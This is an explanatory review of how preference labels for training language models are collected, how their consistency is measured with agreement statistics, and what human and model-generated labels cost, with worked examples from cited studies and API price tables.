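# Cost and consistency of preference labels for language models: model-generated labels, predetermined criteria and staged annotation

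## What is a preference label, and how are its cost and consistency measured?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better. Developers of large language models collect these labels because a model that has only learned to predict the next word of web text does not reliably follow instructions. People can often pick the better of two answers even when they could neither write a good one nor state a formula for quality. The usual way to train on the labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to the feedback, then train the main model to score highly on it (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that annotators preferred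 the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on demonstrations and preference labels to those of GPT-3, which is over a hundred times its size.

The annotator may be a person or another language model, and the definitions below apply to both. Developers usually buy a model's labels through a commercial API.

### One pair through the pipeline

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives an example of a hard comparison between two short summaries written by a language model. The prompt is a Reddit post in which a newly engaged user says she dreads shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was fourteen, her future mother-in-law is coming along, and she fears she will break down and give offence. In summary A, she doubts whether to try on dresses and whether her bridal party can get things done. In summary B, she expects to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend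 her mother-in-law. The researchers considered A inaccurate, and B accurate but missing the essence of the post. Four annotators chose A and three chose B.

Collecting seven labels for one pair was unusual. The project normally bought one label per pair to cover more pairs, so a pair like this would enter the training data as "A" or "B" depending on who happened to label it.

The label next trains the reward model, which is a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. It takes a prompt x and one response y and returns a score r(x, y). For each pair, training reduces the loss

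−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the chosen response, y_l the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A label for A raises A's score relative to B's. Only the difference counts: adding ten points to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

Finally the language model writes summaries of new posts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The researchers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the tuned model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what annotators want. In the summarization project, annotators judged the summaries better after light optimization, but heavy optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

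### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

The loss comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ) = exp r(A) / ( exp r(A) + exp r(B) )

Two responses with equal scores split the votes evenly. A gap of 1 gives the better response 73% of the votes, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%, so labels are noisier when the scores are closer. The noise also depends on the annotator. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) illustrates this with a temperature that divides the gap. If a pair is labeled correctly 90% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers that to 75%.

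*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the model of human choice behind the Bradley-Terry formula. In this model, each annotator holds a private value for each response, adds random noise to it, and picks the response with the higher total. The formula follows exactly if the noise has one particular distribution. The standard pipeline then pools everyone's labels and fits a single reward, which assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality and differ only by random noise.

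On that assumption, the four-to-three vote on the wedding post means that the two summaries are nearly equal, with scores about 0.3 apart. It could equally mean that four people care about coverage and three about accuracy, and that all seven would vote the same way tomorrow. A single pooled score cannot represent such a stable split. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists this as a violation of the model, along with cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot recover the mix of tastes among annotators, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the formula is still used mainly because it yields a simple loss.

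### Label formats

The simplest format is the forced choice. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had annotators choose the best of four responses, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them into the data as separate examples.

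A graded choice also records how strong the preference is. The five-point scale in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) runs from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert contrasts this with the eight-point scale used for early versions of Claude, which has no midpoint, so the labeler must favor one response.

A separate rating is a score for a single response. Ouyang and colleagues collected an overall rating from 1 to 7 alongside a checklist of yes-or-no items, such as whether the response followed the instruction, made up facts or gave harmful advice. Ratings are harder to compare between people than choices are, though they seem to carry more information. Ziegler and colleagues tried a scale of 1 to 10 and abandoned it because good annotators used the scale differently from one another, scores drifted as the model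 changed, and when most scores were 7 or 8, a careless annotator could pass the quality checks by guessing in that range.

Most of this detail never reaches the reward model. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the data to one chosen and one rejected response per pair and stores the ratings separately.

### Agreement statistics

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. Guessing alone produces some of it: 50% with two options, 25% with four. Chance-corrected statistics allow for this, and Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, give the form that many of them share:

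κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

A_o is the observed agreement, and A_e is the agreement expected if annotators used each label as often as they usually do but ignored the item. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement equal to A_e.

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators and computes A_e from how often each one picks each side. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two and computes A_e from the rates pooled across all annotators. Suppose one annotator picks the left-hand response 70% of the time, the other 50%, and they agree on 72% of pairs of responses. Cohen's A_e is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.44. Together they pick the left-hand response 60% of the time, so Fleiss' A_e is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and kappa is 0.42. With more than two annotators, A_o is the share of annotator pairs that match. The seven people who judged the wedding summaries form 21 pairs of annotators,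 of which nine match, or 43%.

Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It can also take into account the distance between labels, so that "much better" against "slightly better" counts as a smaller disagreement than a reversed preference. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses it for these reasons, on five-point ratings where each annotator saw only some of the items.

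All of these statistics depend on how evenly annotators use the labels. With 72% agreement, if both annotators choose each side half the time, A_e is 0.50 and kappa is 0.44. If both give one label 80% of the time, A_e rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and kappa drops to 0.04/0.32 = 0.125. On the verbal scale of Landis and Koch, as *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) reproduces it, kappa falls from "moderate" to "none to slight". The drop reflects weak agreement on the rarer label. In the second case, both annotators give the common label on 66% of pairs and the rare one on only 6%, so when one gives the rare label, the other does too just 30% of the time, against 20% by chance.

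Kappa depends on how evenly the ratings are distributed as well as on how often annotators agree. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports 78.6% exact agreement on the form of legal summaries but a kappa of −0.11, because nearly all the ratings were the same score. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) had two annotators judge whether a user's stored preference applied to a situation. The answers were balanced by design, and 99.25% agreement gave a kappa of 0.985.

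Statisticians disagree about how to handle this, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes. Gwet objects that the usual baseline treats every rating as if it were random, while Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability really is hard to reach when the items are nearly all alike. Gwet's alternative, AC1, gives 0.59 for the lopsided example, and a coefficient with the baseline fixed at one half gives 0.44. Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the coefficient before seeing the results and reporting it with the raw agreement and label shares.

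For preference pairs, kappa also depends on how the labels are coded. Suppose two annotators each prefer a new model's responses to an old model's 80% of the time, agree on 72% of pairs, and see the responses in random order. Their kappa is 0.44 if the labels are coded as "left" or "right", but 0.125 if the same judgements are coded as "new" or "old". A kappa is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without knowing the coding and the share of each label.

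### Agreement with whom, and why it is not validity

Annotators can agree with one another, with the researchers who designed the task, or with their own earlier labels. On Reddit summaries with four options, Ziegler and colleagues found that annotators agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers only 38% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time. The annotators, unlike the researchers, seem to have shared a habit of judging accuracy by whether a summary copied from the post, which is quick to check. The tuned model copied whole sentences in 71% of cases, and annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of posts. Ziegler and colleagues interpreted this as a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the annotators evaluated.

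Test-retest consistency, the rate at which an annotator gives the same label again later, helps distinguish carelessness from differences in taste. In *WorldJen* (2026), a study of generated video, one annotator repeated 89.7% of 750 choices, while different annotators agreed 66.9% of the time, so much of the disagreement between annotators probably reflected stable differences. But in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people who repeated text comparisons after three days made the same choice only 68.0% of the time, so even one person's labels can be inconsistent.

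Validity is how well a label tracks the quality it is meant to measure, and no agreement statistic measures it. Annotators who always picked the longer response would have a kappa of 1, both with each other and with themselves, whatever the responses contained. Milder forms of this problem are common. An annotator may reward confidence in a wrong answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and Ouyang and colleagues note that their annotators had to guess what the users who wrote the prompts intended. Agreement with the researchers is a closer measure of validity, but only where the researchers' judgement is itself the standard. Teams can also raise agreement by choosing easier pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that agreement depends heavily on the difference in quality between the two responses, and that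 maximizing it leaves comparisons from which a model can learn little.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Under strong assumptions, agreement does give an estimate of accuracy. Suppose every pair has one right answer, each annotator finds it with probability p, and their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)², and hence p = ½ (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))

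Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement between labelers, which implies that a single label is right about 84% of the time. A reward model that always found the right answer would match a label equally often, so its measured accuracy can exceed the agreement rate.

The estimate of 84% accuracy assumes that all pairs are equally hard, so it is an upper bound if some are harder than others. If some pairs are obvious and the rest are coin flips, average accuracy is only 72.6%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* provides a partial test. Its annotators agreed with each other, and with researchers, 72% of the time. A majority vote of three annotators should match a researcher on about 78% of pairs if all pairs were equally hard, but voting would not improve agreement if the disagreements were all coin flips. The observed figure was 77%, which favours the higher accuracy estimate,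 at least for the subset of pairs with enough labels.

Inferring accuracy from agreement can fail for two reasons. First, annotators may share a bias. When they make the same mistakes, their agreement is counted as accuracy, and the formula gives the same agreement rate for annotators who are right 84% of the time as for annotators who are wrong 84% of the time. Second, there may be no single right answer. If 84% of people prefer A on every pair and 16% sincerely prefer B, agreement is again about 73%, though nobody has made an error.

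### The components of cost

The cost of a usable label includes finding prompts and generating the pair of responses, as well as paying an annotator to compare them. Ouyang and colleagues took most prompts from users of an earlier model, removed near-duplicates and filtered out personal information. Annotators spend most of their time reading. The summarization project paid them by the hour regardless of output, which removes the incentive to rush but means the buyer pays more for pairs that take longer to compare.

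Training and guidelines are largely fixed costs, so they add most to the cost per label when the dataset is small. The summarization researchers labelled pairs themselves, discussed their disagreements, wrote instructions and paid new annotators to practise on a shared set. Checking the labels then requires labelling some pairs again. Ziegler and colleagues had five people answer 5% of the queries, an average of 1.2 labels per distinct query. Their contractor also mixed in a gold set of items on which trusted annotators had already agreed, to find and remove workers who labelled poorly.

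Discarded labels cost as much as kept ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgements for failed attention checks and other faults, so each label it kept cost about 18% more than its nominal price. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the buyer throws out much of the first batches while the instructions are still changing.

Delay is harder to measure in money. When Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training, they had to pause the run whenever labeling fell behind schedule. By the time the checks identified a poor annotator, they had already trained the reward model on some of that person's labels.

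## What do human preference labels cost, and how consistent are they?

The cost of a human preference label depends mainly on the annotator's hourly wage and how long the two responses take to read. A label can cost ten cents for a pair of short answers and several dollars for a pair of research reports.

### Pay by kind of annotator

Researchers often recruit annotators through Prolific, a website that matches paid participants with online studies. Its recommended rate was $12 an hour, according to *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). Three papers from 2026 give hourly rates between $12 and $16. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, on hate speech in TikTok comments, reports £9, or about $12. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned $14, and workers who checked annotations of legal evidence for *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion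 Games* earned $16.

Annotators with relevant degrees cost more. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) reports that the annotators for RAGTruth, an earlier dataset of false statements in model answers, had degrees in English, communications or related fields and earned $25 an hour through a professional vendor.

Buyers pay platform fees on top of annotators' wages. The TikTok researchers spent £234 on wages and £77.92 on fees, so the fees added a third to the wage bill. In total they paid $416 for 5,000 labelled comments, or 8.3 cents each. At £9 an hour, £234 pays for 26 hours of work, or about 19 seconds per comment.

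### From hourly pay to cost per pair

A preference pair takes longer to label because the annotator has to read a prompt and two responses. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied this reading in *Tracing How Annotators Think* by blurring the text except around the mouse pointer and recording the pointer's movements. They had 300 Prolific participants label 1,000 pairs, with three people labelling each pair. A prompt and its two responses averaged 356 words, and participants spent about a third of a second per word on the responses. At that pace, reading the whole text takes roughly two minutes, though some people in a pilot complained that the blur slowed them down.

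Each participant received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, which works out to 30 cents per judgement and 90 cents per pair. The pay was only about $9 an hour for the reading, and less with the tutorial included.

A buyer can estimate the cost of other projects in the same way:

cost per pair = (hourly wage × minutes per judgement / 60) × judgements per pair × (1 + fee) / share of judgements kept

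At $12 an hour, a two-minute judgement costs 40 cents. A pair costs about $1.90 with three judgements, a one-third fee added, and 84% of judgements kept, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) divides the labour bill of an earlier project by the number of samples it produced, and estimates that similar data would cost a buyer $1.30 to $1.55 per sample today. This estimate covers only annotators' labour.

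A small trained team can be cheaper, but collecting the labels can take months. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with each judgement taking between ten seconds and five minutes. The team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

Expert comparisons of long texts are much more expensive. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hired 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare research reports written by language models. They encouraged the experts to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and paid per pair at a rate above the local minimum wage. At RAGTruth's $25 an hour, one judgement would cost $4.17 to $6.25. Each pair received three judgements, which would cost $12.50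 to $18.75 in total. Judging all 5,651 pairs three times would take about 2,800 to 4,200 hours of reading.

| Source | Annotators and material | Time per judgement | Cost per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Prolific workers, single comments | About 19 seconds | $0.083, including platform fee |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Small trained team, response pairs | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10 to $0.70 |
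| de Langis and colleagues | Prolific workers, pairs averaging 356 words with the prompt | About 2 minutes | $0.30, including tutorial |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Prolific workers, responses to their own past queries | At most about 2 minutes | $0.47, for 15 pairs in half an hour |
| Lv and colleagues | Experts, pairs of research reports | 10 to 15 minutes | $4.17 to $6.25, if pay were $25 an hour |

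Labels can cost more than their nominal price when many of them are unusable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) gives an example from a different task, deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers disregarded 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75. In a small pilot, the students were also more accurate than crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English (80.8% versus 68.5%), although the difference could be due to chance.

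### How often annotators agree

Early RLHF projects reported agreement rates between 63% and 77%. Bai and colleagues, who in 2022 released a large dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, agreed with their annotators 63% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The summarization project's 77% was for majority votes, which should agree more often than single labels.

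De Langis and colleagues took pairs from the helpfulness part of Bai's dataset and had three annotators label each one. The annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, which corresponds to an agreement rate of about 63% if the choices split evenly between left and right. The new labels matched the original ones 59% of the time. By contrast, *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples.

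Lv and colleagues found 71.4% agreement between pairs of experts and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. All three experts chose the same report in 57.8% of cases. Agreement varied by topic, with a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If choices were evenly split in each topic, two experts would have agreed about 75% of the time on law and regulation and 67% of the time on the arts. The researchers attribute the difference to how verifiable claims are in each field.

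These results don't show that annotators have become more or less consistent since 2022, because the pairs, people and instructions differ. Lv and colleagues made the task harder by discarding weak reports before the comparison. But they also trained their experts on 20 practice pairs, admitted only those who matched at least 80% of the trusted labels, and asked them to read both reports in full. Participants in the mouse-tracking study had only two practice items. Training and time may have offset the difficulty of the harder pairs, though neither study tested this directly.

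Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on their labels, and consider their best system, at 65.7%, close to it. That ceiling is right if every pair is either obvious or so close that experts choose at random. But if all pairs were equally hard, 71.4% agreement would imply that experts are right 83% of the time, and a perfect judge would match their majority votes on about 92% of pairs. The system could then have far more room to improve than the researchers suggest.

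### How often annotators agree with themselves

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response again in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when the original answer was "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it was "slightly better".

With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the overall figure would be about 11 percentage points even if the comparisons were independent. A gap as large as the one between strong and slight preferences would arise by chance about one time in six. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so someone guessing would repeat their choice less than half the time, which puts 58.6% more than 8.6 points above chance.

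The researchers decided that slight preferences were too unreliable for testing their reward model, so they kept only the 291 strong preferences from the 972 judgements they had bought. Each strong preference therefore cost more than three times the price of a single judgement.

### Near-equal responses and inattention

When two responses are almost equally good, careful annotators will often disagree. This also makes careless annotators hard to find, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show with a simple model. An annotator judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. A careful annotator picks the first response with probability p, the share of people who prefer it, and an expert who checks the work picks it with probability q. The chance that the annotator and the expert agree is

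½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

If p and q are both 0.9, a fully careful annotator matches the expert 82% of the time, compared with 50% for one who always flips a coin. If both are 0.6, the careful annotator's rate falls to 52%, which is almost impossible to distinguish from guessing.

Liu and colleagues estimated that, on three of four real datasets, an expert would have to check about 100 to 500 labels per annotator to reduce the error to a reasonable level, even on the optimistic assumption that the expert knows the true preference probabilities. An annotator may produce only 1,000 labels a week, so a buyer who can afford that many expert checks could pay the experts to label the data instead.

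Their alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice. If a careful annotator's second answer is a coin flip with probability δ, the two answers agree with probability ½ + η(1 − δ)/2. This method needs no expert and does not depend on how other people would vote. It works well when δ is small, but the repeat test on memory use suggests that δ may be large. Ignoring ties, 68% agreement could come from someone who is always careful but gives an unstable answer on 64% of pairs, or equally from someone who pays attention to only 36% of pairs and never changes their mind about those. The check also assumes that careless people answer at random, so it misses anyone who follows a fixed shortcut.

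Reading behaviour gives more direct evidence about attention. De Langis and colleagues found that annotators often decide before they finish reading. Annotators skipped more of the response they rejected than of the one they chose, and the skipped words clustered near the ends of responses, so an error there can go unnoticed. But annotators who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as those who disagreed (58% and 57%), so skimming does not explain the disagreement in this dataset.

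Hesitation was a better predictor of disagreement. Annotators who moved back and forth between the two responses disagreed more often, and those who disagreed read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315 for those who agreed. However, rereading a section was more common among annotators who agreed. Most of these differences are small, but they fit the view that many disagreements come from hard choices rather than carelessness.

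### Unclear criteria and real differences of taste

Two careful annotators can also disagree because they interpret the instructions differently. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each could apply that reading consistently and pass any repeat test, so researchers need other ways to find the problem, such as interviewing annotators about how they understood the instructions.

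Clearer instructions can resolve some of these conflicts. Lv and colleagues defined four qualities and told their experts how to prioritize them when they conflicted: answering the question came first, followed by usefulness, completeness and coherence. They set no fixed weights because they wanted the labels to capture how people trade these qualities off.

Other disagreements would remain under any instructions. Two people may understand "helpful" in the same way and still want different amounts of detail, or hold different political values. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the remedy depends on the cause. If annotators interpret the question differently, developers need to change it, but if annotators' values differ, developers might train a model that adapts to different users.

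### Preferences formed when asked

Ghafouri and colleagues also make the more basic objection that some annotators may have no preference to report. They draw on survey research that goes back to the 1960s, when Converse asked people the same political questions at different times and found that many gave almost unrelated answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In other cases people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a change of wording can change the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad response probably record stable preferences, but they are concerned about judgements about values, such as harm or political neutrality.

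The researchers looked at ratings in two public datasets. One of them, PRISM, contains exchanges that the same person rated more than once. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers found 44 cases in which ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57% of these as non-attitudes, 32% as preferences constructed on the spot, 9% as task failures, such as not reading carefully, and 2% as genuine but unsettled views.

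These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, so they do not mean that 57% of all ratings are empty. The classification also depends heavily on how the researchers read the content. They treat an unstable rating as a non-attitude when the exchange gives no plausible basis for a preference, and as a constructed preference when it raises real considerations. This definition largely explains why trivial greetings produced only non-attitudes.

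The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. Among paired ratings of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the result, and that averaging more labels will not remove the bias. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also say it is still unknown whether filtering out inconsistent annotators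 would produce a better reward model.

The inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, which is evidence against simple inattention as the explanation. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits also explained almost none of the variation, so a buyer could not avoid the problem by screening annotators for those traits.

Both datasets use numerical ratings, which are more prone to drift than choices between two responses. The argument therefore applies less directly to preference pairs, although the 68% repeat rate for choices about memory use suggests that pairwise choices can drift too.

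### The case for keeping disagreement

Most pipelines settle disagreement by majority vote or discard the pairs on which annotators split, and both practices lose information. After a majority vote, a pair that divides annotators four to three looks the same as one on which all seven agree. Discarding split pairs leaves too few examples of contested questions, where developers often most need to know what people think. As de Langis and colleagues note, other researchers have proposed training on the distribution of votes instead of a single winner.

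Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which a developer can reasonably train on. They object only when the variation reflects no preference or depends on features that a model should not learn, such as the order of the responses.

The dispute thus depends on whether the same people would split the same way if they voted again. Most of the disagreement in *WorldJen*, the study of generated video, was probably stable and worth keeping, whereas a large part of any split in the memory study would probably be noise. A project can find out which case applies by having the same annotators judge a small subset of pairs again, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. Repeating 5% of judgements would add about 5% to the wage bill, far less than buying a second label for every pair.

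### Annotators who use language models

A paid annotator can also use a language model to do the task. The incentive is strongest when annotators are paid per pair, since pasting two responses into a chatbot takes seconds and reading them takes minutes. The buyer would then pay the human price for a model-generated label, without getting the independent human judgement that justifies it.

Ordinary quality checks are poorly suited to catching workers who rely on a chatbot. Workers who use the same chatbot would tend to agree with each other, which could raise the agreement rate and make the data look better. Lv and colleagues required a short written reason for each choice and flagged pairs that took less than three minutes, but a worker can have a chatbot write the reason and then wait before submitting. Mouse tracking is somewhat better evidence that someone read the text, but it cannot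 show whether that person made the choice.

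## How do commercial language models label preferences, and at what price?

A buyer can send preference pairs to a commercial language model instead of a human annotator. The supplier charges for both the text sent to the model and the text it generates, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). In 2023, labeling a pair of short summaries this way cost about six cents. At late-2026 prices, it costs between a fortieth of a cent and twelve cents, depending on the model and how much it writes before giving its label.

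### From prompt to verdict

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) labelled pairs with PaLM 2, a family of general-purpose Google models not trained specifically as judges. Their prompt begins with instructions, sometimes followed by a worked example. It then presents the pair and ends with a line such as "Preferred Summary=", which the model completes.

The short version of the instructions only tells the model to choose the better summary. The long version defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as guidelines for human annotators do, but does not rank them. For a pair like the wedding-dress summaries, where one is more accurate and the other covers more of the post, the model still has to choose which criterion to give more weight.

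The researchers called the model twice to get reasoning before the verdict. They first asked it to explain which summary was better, then added the explanation to the prompt and asked for a choice. The verdict therefore depends partly on the explanation, including any mistakes in it. In one of their examples, the explanation included the false claim that a summary described the poster's girlfriend as a college graduate.

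The researchers took the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" and rescaled them to add up to one, instead of reading the verdict as text. If "1" has a probability of 0.45 and "2" has 0.30, the result is a soft label of 60% to 40%. A buyer whose API does not return token probabilities has to use the written answer, which gives a hard label for one side.

The two kinds of label train the reward model differently. With a soft label p for response A, the loss becomes

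−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

where Δ is A's reward score minus B's. At p = 0.6 the loss is lowest when Δ is about 0.4, so training stops pushing the scores apart at that point. With a hard label, a larger gap always lowers the loss. But the 60% measures how strongly the model leans towards one token. Nothing in the procedure ties it to the share of people who would choose A.

### Correcting for position bias

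Many models favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured this by labelling each pair of summaries twice, swapping their order the second time. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, the small one in 21% and the extra-small one in 56%, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

The direction of the bias also varied by model. When the largest model chose the same position in both orders, it chose the first in 94% of cases, while the two smaller models nearly always chose the second. A buyer therefore cannot correct every model by marking down the first response. These are 2023 models, and current ones may have quite different rates, but anyone who runs both orders can measure them at no extra cost.

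The researchers corrected for the order of the responses by averaging the two results. If the model gives A a 70% chance when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the averaged label is 55% for A. With hard labels, the model would pick A the first time and B the second, so the buyer would have to record a tie or drop the pair. Dropping 18% of pairs raises the cost of each remaining label by 22%, and dropping 56% more than doubles it.

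Averaging the probabilities from both orders recovers the right choice more reliably than the strength of the preference. Suppose the model's underlying score gap between A and B is d, and being first adds b to a response's score. The model then gives A a probability of σ(d + b) when A is first and σ(d − b) when A is second. The average is above one half exactly when d is positive, so the bias cannot reverse the label. But if d is 1 and b is 2, the average is 0.61, whereas an unbiased model would give 0.73. Under these assumptions, averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would recover d exactly.

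Running each pair in both orders doubles the cost. Running each pair once, in a random order, is cheaper. This prevents either response from having a systematic advantage across the dataset, but the bias remains in the individual labels as noise.

### Scoring one response at a time

A model can also give each response its own score. Lee and colleagues asked for a number from 1 ("awful") to 10 ("perfect") and again used the probabilities, this time of all ten numbers:

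score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the model assigns a probability of 20% to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. Using only the most likely number would give a 7 and leave many pairs tied.

Scoring responses separately takes far fewer calls than comparing them in pairs when a prompt has many responses. Nine responses take nine calls to score, while comparing all 36 pairs in both orders takes 72. Each call also contains only one response, so presentation order cannot affect the score. However, the model has to apply the same standard across calls, and inconsistent use of the scale was one reason Ziegler and colleagues abandoned human ratings.

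Lee and colleagues used these scores directly as the reward during training, without a reward model. The labelling model then has to score every new response as training runs, so they used the extra-small PaLM 2 to reduce computation.

A buyer can also ask for several scores per response. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of text, images, audio and video built with help from human annotators and commercial models such as GPT-4o. Its format gives each response a score from 0 to 3 for each quality, such as following the prompt or giving enough detail, along with a written reason. The reasons make a label easier to check, but they lengthen the output, and suppliers usually charge several times more for output than for input.

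### The 2023 cost estimate

Lee and colleagues estimated that a model label for a pair of Reddit summaries cost less than a tenth as much as a human one. The prompt with the long instructions averaged 830 tokens, and the explanation averaged 61. At the time, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so each call cost about 2.9 cents. Running the prompt with the summaries in both orders cost 5.7 cents, which the researchers rounded to $0.06.

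The price of human labels is based on Google Cloud's labelling service, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, which would cost $0.67 to label at the middle of that range.

Both prices in this comparison are less certain than the calculation suggests. PaLM 2 produced the labels, so the estimate pairs GPT-4's price with the quality of another model's labels. The estimate also counts only one reading of the prompt in each order, although the procedure needs a second reading to get the verdict. If the supplier charged for that in full, a label would cost about 11 cents, or about a sixth of the human price. The human price of $0.67 is itself near the top of the range that the *Skywork-Reward-V2* team paid. At the 30 cents per judgement paid in the mouse-tracking study, a human label would cost about five times as much as a GPT-4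 label at 5.7 cents, rather than twelve times as much.

The researchers acknowledge that they left out the training of human annotators, the higher pay of experts and the cost of setting up the model. Setup can be expensive because it requires human labels. Lee and colleagues compared their prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task that people had already labelled. They took these pairs from public datasets, but a buyer with new material would have to pay for the labels, which at $0.67 each would cost about $2,000 to $2,700 per task.

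### The same job at current prices

Prices are now much lower. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in November 2026. At those prices, the 2023 job would cost 0.45 cents per pair, or half that if the buyer sends the pairs as a batch and waits for the results. The table's prices for OpenAI models come from OpenAI's *Pricing* in September 2026.

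| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per pair, 61 output tokens per call | Cost per pair, 1,061 output tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | $30 / $60 | $0.057 | $0.177 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.023 | $0.123 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.018 | $0.098 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.009 | $0.049 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.0045 | $0.025 |
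| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0002 | $0.0012 |

All costs are for both orders, without a batch discount. They are approximate because each model tokenizes text differently.

At these prices, the human labels used to choose and check the prompt can cost more than the model labels. Sonnet 5.5 could label all 92,000 pairs in the public dataset of summaries for about $420, roughly a fifth of the cost of 3,000 human labels at $0.67 each.

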